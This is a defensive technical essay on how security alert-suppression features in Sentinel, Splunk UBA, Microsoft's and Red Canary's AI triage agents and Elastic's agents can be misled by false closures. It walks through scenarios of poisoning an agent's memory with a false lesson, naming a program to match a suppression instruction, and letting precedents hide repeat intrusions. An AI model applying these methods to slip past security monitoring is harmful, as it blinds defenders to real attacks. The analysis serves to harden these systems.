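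The protection the person provides depends on what they know beyond the labels. The editor simulates how many alerts a changed query would have produced, which gives them one useful test. If excluding an address removes more alerts than the false positives can account for, the address probably appears in true positives too. This test would catch an overly broad exclusion if the labels are genuine, but not if someone has manipulated them, because the simulated alerts would then fall by exactly the expected amount.

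An engineer is much more likely to catch a false closure by asking the owner whether the machine is supposed to scan outside servers. In the example of the office computer, the owner would say no. But asking takes longer than clicking a plus sign, and an engineer who has accepted twenty sensible recommendations may not check the next one. Practical 365 recommends that at least one other person approve each exclusion and that teams review all exclusions every three months. A second approver helps only if they also look into the entity, because two people reading the same pair of labels will usually agree.

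### Automation rules made from one incident

Sentinel also lets an analyst use a single incident to create an exception. In the Azure portal, the analyst opens the incident and chooses to create an automation rule. Sentinel fills in the name of the detection rule and the entities that may have caused the false positive. It sets the new rule to close any later incident that matches. The analyst can change the closing reason, add a comment, and apply the exception to more detection rules.

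This doesn't require correlating incidents, and often doesn't require a second person. Microsoft notes that analysts often create these exceptions themselves, whereas engineers typically make changes to a detection rule's query. An analyst whom an attacker has just misled may therefore also write the exception minutes later, still believing the mistaken explanation.

The exception can also be much wider than the evidence supports if the analyst follows Microsoft's example and extends it from one address to the subnet. A subnet commonly has 256 addresses, and the incident may have involved only one. Microsoft's sample code for excluding subnets from a query lists two blocks that together contain 40,960 addresses. Excluding a range can be reasonable, for instance when a company runs a group of scanners on a dedicated subnet. On an ordinary office network, though, an attacker who got one machine's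 incident closed could then work from any machine on that subnet under the same exception.

| | Accepted recommendation | Automation rule from one incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Incidents closed as false positives in the last 14 days | One incident |
| Scope | One entity under one detection rule | The entities and detection rules that the analyst selects, or a whole subnet |
| Later matches | No alert | An alert, and an incident that closes automatically |
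| Duration | Until someone edits the query | 24 hours, unless the analyst sets a later date |
| Record of what it hid | Source logs only | Each closed incident, with a reason and perhaps a comment |

The 24-hour default is a strong safeguard against a wrong closure, because an attacker who returns the next day will trigger a normal incident. It is also easy to remove, and Shezaf advises analysts who want a permanent exception to set the expiry date far in the future. Even then, a reviewer can list everything the rule closed.

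Teams still have a practical reason to choose the exclusion. Practical 365 prefers changing a custom rule's query where possible, so that incidents that close immediately don't burden analysts or distort managers' statistics. But for someone investigating an old attack, those incidents are the most useful record the exception could have left.

The record of the exception itself is weaker because Microsoft's audit table covers only detection rules, not the automation rules that close incidents. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced audit logs for automation in November, as a preview in the Defender portal.

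A temporary exception may also help create a permanent one. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an incident as a false positive and creates an automation rule that closes later matches the same way. If two more incidents arrive before the rule expires, the record will contain three false positives that share an entity, although a person looked at only one. The recommendation in the 2021 example was based on fewer. Microsoft does not say whether its models leave out automatic closures. If the models count them, an engineer could accept a permanent exclusion based on a single mistaken judgement.

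The move to the Defender portal changes this feature more than it changes tuning insights. According to Microsoft, analysts there can't create an automation rule directly from an incident. They have to build it from scratch, without the suggested entities. Defender also combines related alerts into larger incidents. *Anatomy of the change* (Kumar, Pena and colleagues, 2026) describes how one incident can now represent a whole attack that previously appeared as several separate records.

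Grouping alerts from different sources into one incident usually helps analysts, but it makes automatic closing riskier. An automation rule limited to the port-scan rule runs on any incident that contains one of its alerts, even if other alerts are also present. Microsoft warns that automation may receive data that the team didn't anticipate, and advises customers to review their rules. If an intruder took over the scanner and installed malware on it, Defender might put the scan and the malware in the same incident. An automation rule written for the nightly scan could then close both, with a comment that the scanner was authorised.

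## Splunk: suppressing anomalies that resemble past false positives

Splunk, a data and security software company owned by Cisco, built a feature that marks later alerts if they look enough like one an analyst has marked as a false positive. Nobody writes a condition for this, and the software doesn't produce a readable one. An exclusion in Sentinel, by contrast, names the entity it ignores, so an engineer can read and question it.

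The False Positive Suppression Model is a feature of Splunk User Behavior Analytics (UBA). UBA learns what is normal for each user and device, reports departures from it as anomalies, and combines related anomalies into threats. Splunk added the model in version 5.4.0, in 2024. Splunk stopped selling UBA in December 2025 and will end support on 31 January 2027, although customers with longer licences can keep using it without fixes.

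### From one tag to a daily search

Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts*, by the company's engineer Xiao Lin, and the product documentation in Splunk's *Batch models* describe the process:

1. An analyst decides that an anomaly is a false alarm and adds it to a watchlist named "False Positive". UBA stores this tag in a database.
2. The model turns each anomaly into text. The text includes the user or device ID, the detection that raised the anomaly, the names and values of the measurements behind it, and descriptions.
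3. A neural network converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers. It learns to do this from the anomalies themselves, without using labels, and gives similar anomalies similar vectors.
4. At 3:30 every morning, after UBA's other overnight models have run, the model compares new anomalies with the ones analysts have tagged and ranks them by similarity.
5. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.99 by default, the model tags the new anomaly as a false positive.

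Splunk tags matching anomalies but leaves them in the table so that analysts can still find any true positives among them. Splunk also says that putting an anomaly on a watchlist doesn't change any risk scores, so a wrongly tagged anomaly can probably still contribute to a threat. A Sentinel exclusion is much more drastic because it prevents the alert from being created. Analysts can still miss a wrongly tagged anomaly if they skip or filter out tagged ones, which is what the feature is meant to let them do.

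Routine cleanup can make the loss permanent. UBA can process only a limited number of anomalies, and Splunk tells administrators to keep the number under control. An administrator can filter the table by watchlist and delete everything it shows, and false positives are obvious candidates. Nobody can restore a permanently deleted anomaly, and any threat that depended on it may disappear too.

From version 5.4.1, an administrator can also connect the model to an external large language model. A different setting then caps how many anomalies the model will classify as false. The cap limits how many anomalies a wrong tag can affect, but Splunk doesn't say whether an anomaly must still reach some minimum similarity. If there is no minimum, the model might tag fairly dissimilar anomalies on a day with few anomalies, because nothing closer was available.

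### What a threshold of 0.99 allows

Splunk does not name its measure of similarity. A common choice for vectors like these is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

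Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and an analyst tagged an anomaly at (10, 0). A new anomaly at (10, 1.4) would have a similarity of 100 / (10 × 10.097), or 0.9903, and the model would tag it. Another at (10, 1.5) would score 0.9889 and stay untagged. The cut-off is an angle of about 8 degrees between the new vector and the tagged one.

Lowering the threshold widens that angle, and the effect grows quickly with the number of dimensions (how many numbers each vector contains). With three dimensions, the matching directions form a circular patch on a globe, centred on the tagged anomaly. The patch's area is proportional to one minus the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 makes the patch five times larger. The table gives the size of the matching region around one tag, relative to its size at the default threshold.

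| Threshold | Largest angle from the tag | Size with 3 dimensions | Size with 10 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 5 | about 1,300 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 10 | about 28,000 |

Splunk doesn't publish the number of dimensions, but vectors made from text usually have far more than ten. Real anomalies cluster together, so a region 1,300 times larger won't contain 1,300 times as many. An administrator who wants to lower the threshold would do better to count how many past anomalies, especially confirmed attacks, fall between the old and new values.

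A smaller value for this setting makes the model suppress more anomalies. Splunk's documentation says to choose a smaller value for "less strict suppression", which an administrator could misread as suppressing less.

Splunk's model learns only from false-positive tags, so additional tags can only enlarge the area it covers. If an analyst confirms that an anomaly is a real attack, Splunk describes no way to use that finding to shrink the area around a nearby false-positive tag. ALAC's rule learner had both true and false alerts, so a correct label could force it to narrow a rule.

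An attacker would therefore need only one wrong tag, whereas Sentinel's published example used two. At 0.99, the attacker would then have to keep repeating much the same behaviour. This would constrain someone exploring a network but would hardly affect malware that contacts its controller in the same way every day.

### One tag and 37 matches

Splunk tested the model on a demonstration dataset of 215 artificial anomalies, covering two weeks from 31 March 2024. Of these, 49 were in the category Suspicious Network Connection. On the first day, an analyst tagged one of them, a "DNS Protocol Anomaly" on the device acme-93172303. Over the following days, the model flagged 37 of the 49 (76%) as false positives.

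The model left some anomalies in the category unsuppressed, including ones labelled "SSH Reverse Shell". In a reverse shell, a machine inside the network connects out to another computer and lets whoever controls that computer run commands on the machine. Splunk took this as a sign that the model was working "to a certain extent", because the unsuppressed anomalies differed clearly from the tagged one.

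This is weak evidence. Splunk treated all 49 anomalies as false alarms, so the test could not measure how many attacks the model would mislabel. Splunk doesn't report what happened to the other 166 anomalies, how many devices the 37 matches involved, or how the results changed at other thresholds. The demonstration used only one tag, so it can't support Splunk's claim that the model gets more accurate as analysts add feedback.

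Splunk did not test a wrong tag either. Attackers sometimes smuggle stolen data out of a network inside DNS requests. If acme-93172303 had been doing this and the analyst had misjudged it, the model would probably have flagged the same 37 anomalies, because it compares descriptions and has no independent information about whether an anomaly is harmless. If the demonstration used the default threshold of 0.99, that threshold was loose enough for one mistake to cover three quarters of a category.

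Two alerts can have similar descriptions even when only one is a false positive. *Memoir* (2026) describes a research system for alerts from tools that scan source code for security flaws. Two such alerts may involve nearly the same places in a program, but in one case an outsider controls the data and in the other a check has already made it safe. The system uses similarity only to find past false positives that may be relevant. It then tests whether the reason the old alert was harmless also holds for the new one, and ignores the old case if it doesn't. Splunk's model couldn't easily add this step, because a watchlist tag doesn't record why an anomaly was harmless.

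Analysts can also tag many anomalies at once. Splunk's *Review anomalies on the Anomalies Table* explains how to select every "Unusual Machine Access" anomaly from the security department and put them all on the False Positive watchlist, because security staff often log in to unfamiliar machines. This is reasonable for the department, but an intruder with a stolen security account would produce the same kind of anomaly. Even on a small installation, one action can include up to 100,000 anomalies, so someone who took over an analyst's account could give the model that many false examples in a few clicks.

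### Finding the tag responsible

A Sentinel query shows the excluded address, but UBA has no list of the entities its model suppresses. A reviewer sees tagged anomalies, each tagged because its vector was close to another one. Inspecting the vectors wouldn't help, because their numbers have no plain meaning.

To judge an automatic tag, the reviewer has to find the analyst's tag that caused it, and UBA provides only some of the information needed to do that. The reviewer can see every anomaly on the False Positive watchlist. UBA also logs who added an anomaly to a watchlist and when. It keeps that log for three months by default, though an organisation can copy it elsewhere to keep it longer. But Splunk doesn't describe any link from an automatic tag to the original, or any way to see the similarity score. The two kinds of tag may also be hard to tell apart, since Splunk's notes on a bug it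 fixed in September 2024 use the name "False Positive" for the model's own tags.

The reviewer would have to compare the anomalies by hand. This would be simple in Splunk's demonstration, which had only one original tag. After a year of use there might be hundreds, and several could plausibly explain the same match. Retraining makes the comparison harder because the model trains on successive, overlapping periods of data, so its vectors can shift. A pair that scored 0.989 last month might score 0.991 today. A reviewer would need the old vectors to reproduce an earlier decision, and Splunk doesn't say whether it keeps them.

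If an analyst removes a bad tag, every automatic tag that came from it stays in place until someone removes each one by hand. Splunk says only that the model cannot learn from untagging, so it is unclear whether removing the original tag prevents new matches.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* identifies this as a wider gap. The survey found no formal, auditable way to use analysts' verdicts for tuning without gradually suppressing too much or creating a blind spot for attackers to exploit.

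UBA has other, easier-to-review ways to suppress false alarms. Splunk's *Take action on anomalies with anomaly action rules* describes rules that only administrators can write. One example rule lowers the score when an active employee seems to have travelled impossibly fast and is now in the United States. Each rule has a name, a description and visible conditions, and an administrator can switch it off.

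Analysts can also close a whole threat as "Not a Threat", and UBA then won't raise another with identical entities and behaviour. In Splunk's example, an analyst closes a threat involving the user JohnA and two devices. UBA raises no new threat if JohnA repeats the behaviour on those devices, but the same behaviour from JaneA still raises one. This covers much less than a similarity match, but a wrong closure does more damage in the cases it covers because UBA raises no new threat for anyone to find.

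Splunk's replacement for UBA, part of Enterprise Security Premier, relies on written conditions called finding exclusions. Each applies to one detection, for a fixed period or indefinitely, and administrators can manage them all from one page. They also remove the excluded findings from risk scores, so a bad exclusion can hide more than a tag in UBA did. Splunk's overview of the new product lists thresholds, suppression logic and these exclusions as ways to tune it, but not a similarity model. Splunk (2025) told customers that no data or configuration would transfer automatically, so false tags in UBA should not carry over to the new product.

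### Microsoft Defender Experts: comparing new incidents with past outcomes

Microsoft suppresses incidents by similarity in Defender Experts, a service in which its own analysts investigate incidents for customers. *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise* (Goel, 2025) describes a classifier based on hundreds of thousands of past investigations. It compares each new incident with known outcomes, using the evidence, details of the customer's environment, and intelligence about known threats. If the similarity score is high enough, the classifier grades the incident. Incidents that resemble past false positives are graded as "noise", while those that resemble serious threats go to analysts faster.

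The classifier compares incidents with past threats as well as past false alarms, which gives it a protection that Splunk's model lacks. A manipulated closure would have to outweigh any similar incidents that analysts had correctly identified as attacks. This protection is weaker against a new kind of attack with few or no correctly identified examples. Goel doesn't say whether an outcome at one customer can influence the grade of another customer's incident. If it can, an attacker might get an incident closed as a false alarm at a poorly defended company and benefit from that closure elsewhere.

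Microsoft's analysts also check every incident that the classifier grades as noise, which should catch many errors unless they simply confirm the grade. According to Microsoft's *Managed detection and response*, when analysts close an incident as a false positive or expected activity, the customer can see the classification and may get a written explanation. The customer can therefore question an individual closure, but Microsoft describes no way for them to see which past cases influenced it.

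Goel reports that the classifier automatically handles 50% of noise with "100% precision". Precision here would mean the share of incidents graded as noise that really were noise, so 100% implies that the classifier dismissed no real threats. Goel does not give the number of incidents, the period, or the method used to establish the correct answers. The number of incidents matters because even if analysts checked 1,000 and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 incidents, it could be as high as about 3%.

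Three months later, Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar (2025), in *Charting the Future of SOC*, repeated the 50% figure but called the precision "high". They describe testing Microsoft's newer AI agents, but not this classifier, on historic cases and then alongside human analysts. Microsoft probably measured the classifier against analysts' verdicts, in which case the result would show only how often it agreed with them.

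## Microsoft and Red Canary: written feedback that steers a triage agent

A Splunk watchlist tag records that an anomaly was harmless but not why. Two newer products also record the reason. In Microsoft Defender, an analyst can explain a correction to an AI triage agent in ordinary English, and the agent uses that explanation when it triages similar alerts. Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, lets them describe in a few sentences which activity it should stop reporting. This guidance can hide alerts from analysts as an exclusion does, but how much it covers depends on how a language model interprets it.

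### How Microsoft's agent learns

The Security Alert Triage Agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent. When an employee reports an email as phishing, Defender raises an alert and the agent investigates. It reads the text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, looks at screenshots and, according to Microsoft, consults threat intelligence and other security data. It resolves the alert as a false positive if it classifies the email as harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious.

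An analyst who disagrees can teach the agent in five steps, which Microsoft sets out in its documentation:

1. The analyst changes the classification and writes a reason. On its own, this only goes into an audit record.
2. The analyst chooses to use the feedback to teach the agent and asks the tool to evaluate it.
3. The tool rewrites the reason as a lesson and shows it to the analyst. It checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on similar emails.
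4. If the lesson looks right, the analyst saves it to the agent's memory.
5. When a later alert matches the lesson, the agent uses the lesson as "supporting evidence" for its verdict.

Each alert can produce only one lesson, and a lesson can point to only two verdicts, phishing or not malicious.

In April 2026, Microsoft extended the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, but according to the May documentation, analysts could teach it only on email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft's list of new Defender features through June includes no change to that limit. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that the Triage Agent in a new product, Microsoft Perception, can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. If Microsoft lets analysts teach the agent on all of those alerts, a false lesson could affect alerts about stolen accounts or malware as well as suspicious emails.

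Feedback on another Microsoft triage agent, which handles insider-risk alerts, goes to the company and does not enter the agent's memory, according to Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025).

### A lesson about a survey company

Suppose a company hires an outside firm, BrightPoll, to survey its staff. BrightPoll sends invitations from surveys@brightpoll.example, asking staff to sign in with their work accounts. An employee reports the email, and the agent classifies it as phishing because the sender is new and the email contains a sign-in request. An analyst who knows about the survey changes the verdict to false positive and writes that survey invitations come from this address and link to brightpoll.example.

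The tool might turn this into a lesson: "An email that invites staff to the survey, comes from surveys@brightpoll.example and links to brightpoll.example is not malicious." The lesson fits the email and contradicts no earlier feedback, so the analyst saves it. Three months later, the next survey goes out and five employees report it. The agent uses the lesson along with its other findings to resolve all five alerts, so no analyst has to read them.

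Now suppose the first email was an attack. An intruder had taken over BrightPoll's mailbox and put a fake sign-in page on its website, and the analyst, knowing that a survey was under way, didn't look closely at the page. The lesson would pass the same checks. The analyst's mistake alone would have meant one missed phishing email, but the lesson also gives the agent a reason to dismiss any employee's report if the intruder sends another email next month.

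The agent could still flag the second email despite the lesson. A Sentinel exclusion removes every match, but this agent still runs its other checks, which could catch a link to known malware. Those checks are less likely to detect a newly made copy of a sign-in page, so the lesson could determine the verdict. Microsoft doesn't publish how much lessons affect verdicts, but researchers have misled other agents by planting false records in their memory.

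The limit of one lesson per alert doesn't help much here, since the intruder needs only one. It also makes the mistake harder to undo, because an analyst who later notices it can't submit the opposite correction on the same alert.

Planting that one lesson is hard, though. An analyst teaches the agent by changing its verdict, so an attacker needs an employee to report an email that the agent flags and an analyst then judges harmless. An intruder with a stolen analyst account can write the correction directly.

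Even a lesson written in good faith would help an intruder who later broke into BrightPoll's mailbox, just as an exclusion for a scanner helps anyone who takes over the scanner.

Lessons will probably also become more lenient over time. The agent resolves the alerts it classifies as harmless, so analysts mostly see the ones it classifies as malicious. They therefore have many more chances to correct overly strict verdicts than overly lenient ones.

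Microsoft's guide to writing feedback offers little help with writing lessons that make the agent more lenient. Each of its six examples of good feedback describes a warning sign or a condition that genuine email should meet, and none simply describes a sender as safe. But the tool ties the feedback to whichever verdict the analyst chose, even if the text doesn't mention that verdict. One example states that file-sharing emails should come only from an authorised provider, Contoso.com. This is a warning about other senders when attached to a phishing verdict, but it could count in favour of anything Contoso sends when attached to a false positive. Attackers can often open accounts with file-sharing services, which then send the attackers' invitations from the service's genuine address.

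The analyst also cannot easily test which emails a lesson will affect. Sentinel's rule editor can simulate how many alerts a new exclusion would remove. Microsoft's preview shows the wording of a lesson, but Microsoft describes no way to try the lesson on past emails before saving it.

### Adding a lesson is easier than removing one

To teach the agent, a person needs at least the agent's own permissions, which include managing alerts and reading email content. Any analyst who handles reported phishing probably has these. The same analyst can write, preview and save a lesson without a second person's approval.

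Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. This much more powerful role also lets someone set up, pause or remove the agent. The restriction makes sense because some lessons tell the agent that a certain kind of email is phishing, and an intruder with a stolen analyst account would want to reject those. But an analyst who discovers a false lesson has to find an administrator, and the agent keeps using the lesson in the meantime.

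Lessons don't appear to expire. Microsoft mentions no expiry date, and when it expanded the Phishing Triage Agent into the current agent, existing feedback carried over automatically. A lesson stays in use until an administrator rejects it or removes the agent.

Administrators also have to manage lessons one at a time. If an intruder used an analyst's account for two weeks and saved forty lessons, the feedback page would show the author and date of each, so an administrator could find them all and reject them individually. Removing the agent would be quicker, but it deletes all feedback, including the good lessons and the records investigators would want to see.

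Finding out which verdicts the forty lessons had affected would be harder. Rejecting a lesson changes only future verdicts, so emails the agent has already dismissed stay dismissed. The agent explains every verdict, but Microsoft doesn't describe a list of the alerts that a particular lesson influenced. Investigators would have to search the resolved alerts, which still exist, for emails that matched the lessons.

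### When the false lesson comes first

The conflict check compares new feedback with earlier feedback on similar emails. It can detect a disagreement but can't determine which side is right, so it favors the earlier lesson. This is useful if an honest analyst gives feedback first. Once the agent has learned that a sender is fraudulent, the check should stop anyone from teaching it that the same sender is safe.

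In the BrightPoll attack, the false lesson came first, so there was no earlier feedback for it to conflict with. Suppose an employee later phones the security team about another odd survey email. An analyst finds that the agent resolved the employee's report, changes the verdict to phishing and submits feedback to teach the agent. The tool rejects the feedback because it conflicts with the false lesson. The analyst can still correct this one alert, but the agent keeps using the false lesson.

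Microsoft suggests two ways to resolve the conflict. The old lesson can be rejected, but only by an administrator, or the analyst can rewrite the new feedback so that it no longer conflicts. Rewriting the feedback could leave the false lesson in place. For example, the analyst might write that survey emails with attachments are phishing, and the agent would still classify the ones with links as safe. A busy analyst can also save the correction without teaching the agent anything.

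Still, the conflict message is probably the system's best warning of a false lesson. It leads the analyst to the earlier feedback, which shows who wrote it, when, and about which alert. Anyone who then reopened the original BrightPoll email would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. But this can happen only after someone has questioned a report that the agent already closed.

### Red Canary: instructions that customers write

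Red Canary investigates suspicious activity for its customers and publishes a "threat" when it finds something they should know about. Its newer documentation calls this service Zscaler MDR. In January 2026, the company introduced Agentic Tuning to handle activity that generally looks suspicious but is normal for a particular customer.

A customer administrator writes an instruction in plain language. According to Red Canary's *Customizations*, the company's AI workflows then check whether the instruction is appropriate and specific enough to act on, and accept it, reject it or suggest changes. Once the instruction is active, an AI system called the Threat Review Agent consults it before publishing anything classed as "Suspicious Activity".

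The agent uses these instructions as its "primary decision criteria". By default it treats the activity as a threat, and it suppresses the threat only if an instruction justifies it. A false instruction could therefore carry more weight than a false lesson in Microsoft's agent, where the lesson is one piece of evidence among several. Customers can use instructions only to suppress threats, not to make Red Canary publish something it would otherwise have left out.

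Customers write these explicit instructions themselves, and Red Canary does not extract them from closures, so a manipulated closure can't produce an instruction directly. However, an administrator might write one after seeing colleagues close the same activity as harmless several times.

The examples in Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026) differ a lot in how much they would let an attacker do. One covers sign-ins from personal devices to three named applications. It applies only if the user completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) and the company's access policy allowed the sign-in, so a stolen password alone would not be enough.

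Another example suppresses any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", because the customer uses that program for testing. Intruders who learned of this instruction could get their own threat suppressed by giving their program that name. A safer version would also specify the test machines and the file's fingerprint, a value calculated from its contents.

Red Canary limits the damage in two ways. The agent can't suppress threats classed as malicious or unwanted software, and the company may override an instruction when it is highly confident the activity is a real threat. The override should work best against obvious attacks, but customers write instructions mainly for ambiguous activity, where someone using a stolen account can look a lot like a travelling employee.

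Straka reports in *The key of AI*, the company's announcement of Agentic Tuning, that early customers saw up to 80% fewer false positives in identity-related detections. This is the vendor's own figure for the best result. Straka doesn't say how many customers there were or how many real threats the instructions suppressed.

### Instructions drawn from comments

In March 2026, Red Canary added a feature that derives rules from closed threats. It reads the comments that users left on threats they had closed as "Authorized, Non-testing behavior", which is roughly what Microsoft calls a benign positive. From these it drafts an "inferred instruction", which has no effect until an administrator activates it.

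In Red Canary's example, a user comments that a sign-in to Zoom was expected. The suggested instruction is broader than the comment:

| Condition | User's comment | Suggested instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Zoom | Zoom |
| Device | Personal devices of the company's users | Any device that the company doesn't manage |
| Network | May include a VPN | Includes unknown VPNs |
| Access policy | The policy allowed this sign-in | No condition |

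An attacker's laptop is also a device the company doesn't manage. The user had given the access policy's approval as the reason not to worry, but the suggestion leaves it out. If some accounts fall outside the policy, or the company later relaxes it, the agent could suppress sign-ins that lack the protection the user was relying on.

The mention of unknown VPNs is also risky. A VPN routes a person's traffic through another computer, which hides their location. In December 2025, Red Canary extended its detection to sign-ins through rented servers and similar connections, because ordinary users rarely use them and attackers often do. An administrator who accepted the Zoom suggestion could hide some of the sign-ins this change was meant to catch.

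Red Canary doesn't say how many comments it takes to produce a suggestion, but its example uses only one. An intruder with a stolen user account might need to close just one threat and leave a believable comment. The administrator's approval is a stronger safeguard than Microsoft's process provides, because it involves someone other than the comment's author. However, the documented procedure is only to change the instruction's status to "Active". As with Sentinel's recommendations, the administrator will catch a false comment only by checking the facts behind it. Comparing the comment with the suggestion would at least reveal the missing condition.

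### Finding what an instruction hid

Red Canary makes it fairly easy to trace a bad instruction. Its *Manage Suppressed Threats* says that every suppressed threat stays in the portal, with the agent's explanation and a link to the instruction it applied. The agent also comments on threats it reviewed but did not suppress, which helps a customer see where an instruction stops applying. An audit log records who changed each instruction and when. An investigator working with Microsoft's lessons or Splunk's tags would have to reconstruct much of this by hand.

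Instructions have no expiry field, so they remain active until an administrator deactivates them. But any administrator who can add an instruction can also deactivate it, which avoids the imbalance in Microsoft's system. Red Canary has a separate place for temporary facts, such as a software migration from March to July, but notes there don't yet affect the agent's decisions.

All of these records are useful only if someone reviews them. By default, suppressed threats trigger no notifications or automated responses and do not appear in reports. Red Canary recommends reviewing them regularly, and a customer can ask for a notification each time the agent suppresses one. These notifications are most useful in the first weeks of a new instruction, since leaving them on permanently would bring back much of the noise.

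Reopening a wrongly suppressed threat doesn't fully restore it, either. A customer may have an automated playbook that suspends an account as soon as Red Canary publishes a threat about it. According to Red Canary's *Timeline Shows Threat Suppressed by Threat Review Agent*, reopening a suppressed threat does not trigger such automations, so an analyst would have to suspend the account by hand. The reopened threat also stays out of the customer's reports and statistics, so a manager who relies on them would not see that an instruction had hidden a real attack.

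## Elastic: an agent that reads a month of past closures before each verdict

When a detection rule fires, the AI agents used by Elastic's own security team read how analysts closed that rule's cases over the last 30 days, then reach a verdict on the new one. The team doesn't turn these closures into written sentences that someone can find, read and switch off, like Microsoft's lessons or Red Canary's instructions. The old cases work as precedents, so they can lead the agents to dismiss later alerts even though nobody has turned them into an exclusion.

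### From the alert to the analyst's phone

*Articles by Maggie Musquez* (2026), written by an automation engineer at Elastic, describes the system as it stood in August 2026. In an earlier version, the agents had access only to the current alert and the logs they could search. Their verdicts were correct about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because it was quicker to work the case themselves. The team kept the same model and gave it more information.

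The new system works in four steps:

1. Fixed queries collect background. One fetches the detection rule's investigation guide, which the rule's engineers wrote to explain how to handle its alerts. Another looks up the user in the company's personnel system and notes whether they joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or work in a riskier department such as the help desk. A third fetches the last 30 days of alerts from the same detection rule that ended in closed cases.
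2. An agent called the Pattern Finder compares the new alert with those cases. It reports what share of them analysts closed as false or benign, whether the activity is rare or common, and which users, machines or addresses keep turning up. It also recommends a severity, which can't go below medium.
3. An investigation agent reads that report, the guide and the alert, and searches the logs for more evidence. It gives a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100%, and a reason of at most 50 words. It must also explain whether the alert matches or contradicts the Pattern Finder's analysis.
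4. A third agent, the Summarizer, combines the results into a comment on the case and a message in the team's Slack channel. Its instructions ask for a one- or two-sentence opening, without hedging, for an analyst who has five seconds.

The analyst then closes the case. If they agree with the agents, they can do this by pressing a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", even from a phone. The button also assigns the case to them, fills in the closure notes and tags the case. Musquez says analysts now clear most alerts with a single click.

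### Which parts of a closure count as true

The Pattern Finder receives several fields from each past case, and the team's prompt gives them different weight.

| Field | Who fills it in | How the Pattern Finder should use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure reason | Analyst | As the truth |
| Summary of why the case was closed | Analyst | As the truth |
| AI verdict and confidence | Agent | To check whether the AI is usually right about this type of case |
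| "AI incorrect" flag | Analyst, if they choose to | To find past AI mistakes |
| Comments | Analysts and agents | To look for patterns |
| User, address and machine | Copied from the alert | To look for repeats |

Separating the analysts' fields from the agents' fields is sensible, because otherwise the agents could treat their own past mistakes as evidence. In one of Musquez's examples, the Pattern Finder found from earlier closures that the AI had too readily classified one rule's alerts as suspicious.

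The one-click button blurs this separation. Musquez doesn't say what text the button puts in the closure notes. If it copies the agent's reason into the summary field, the Pattern Finder will later treat the agent's words as an analyst's account, and therefore as true. Even if it doesn't, the closure reason is still the agent's verdict under an analyst's name. Each click also counts as another case the AI got right.

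### What the 92% measures

After the change, the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92%. The team calculated this by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst chose when closing the case, so "correct" means the two agreed. If both mistook an attack for harmless activity, the team's dashboard would count the verdict as correct. An analyst who started catching attacks that the agents missed would lower the score.

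Some of the rise probably follows from this definition. The agents now read analysts' earlier verdicts on the same rule, which would help them predict the next verdict even if they were no better at recognising attacks. Analysts have also started reading the AI's summary before they choose a closure reason. When the figure was 60%, they were ignoring the summaries, so their judgements were more independent.

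The score also depends on how many cases are harmless. On a detection rule where 48 of 50 cases are false positives, a program that labeled every alert a false positive would score 96% and miss both real threats. Musquez doesn't report how many cases were real threats, or how many of the remaining disagreements were attacks that the agents dismissed.

The improvement is still useful because analysts can work faster with a summary they usually agree with. They overruled the agents in about one case in twelve, so they weren't approving everything. Most verdicts that an alert is harmless are probably right, because most alerts are harmless. But the 92% agreement rate doesn't measure how well the system detects attacks.

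### Forty-eight false positives out of fifty

Musquez uses the same numbers to explain why the history matters. If 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false positives, an agent should know that before judging the next one. This is right to a point, since without other evidence the next alert has about a 4% chance of being real.

Suppose the rule looks for employees who download an unusual number of files, and most of the 48 false positives came from engineers copying code to start a new project. An intruder takes control of one engineer's laptop and uses it to download the company's source code. The Pattern Finder reports that 96% of past cases were false or benign and cites those of the other engineers. The investigation agent sees the engineer's usual laptop and address, and finds no other alerts within five minutes. It returns a verdict of false positive with 90% confidence. The analyst reads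 that an engineer copied code for a project, and presses the button.

This wrong closure barely changes the percentage, which goes from 48 out of 50 (96.0%) to 49 out of 51 (96.1%). It changes the record more, by adding a case about this engineer, laptop and activity that was closed as false. The team instructs the Pattern Finder always to link to a past case with exactly the same type of activity, and to treat the analyst's verdict and summary as the truth. When the intruder comes back for more files, the agents no longer have to infer what this engineer was doing from how other engineers behave, because an analyst seems to have settled the question.

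When a rule rarely fires, a single wrong closure can also change the percentage. If it were the rule's only closed case that month, the Pattern Finder would report that 100% of cases were false or benign. It also reports the number of cases, so a careful reader could see that the percentage is based on only one.

The mistake could also outlast the cases by becoming an ordinary written exclusion, which has no 30-day limit. The investigation agent's report includes a suggestion for tuning the detection rule, unless the agent finds that no tuning is needed, and the Pattern Finder mentions tuning requests that people have already filed. After two dismissed downloads, someone might ask for an exclusion for the engineer's laptop, and an engineer might then add it.

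### When the 30 days run out

Unlike Microsoft's lessons, precedents expire automatically. Whether this helps depends on how often the activity recurs. The table shows what happens with the stolen laptop, assuming an analyst closes each case as false on the day of the alert.

| Day of the alert | Wrong closures the agents can read | Effect of closing it as false again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Creates the first precedent |
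| 20 | Day 0 | Adds a second precedent |
| 45 | Day 20 | Keeps the error going after the day 0 case has expired |
| 80 | None, since day 45 was 35 days ago | Starts a new chain |

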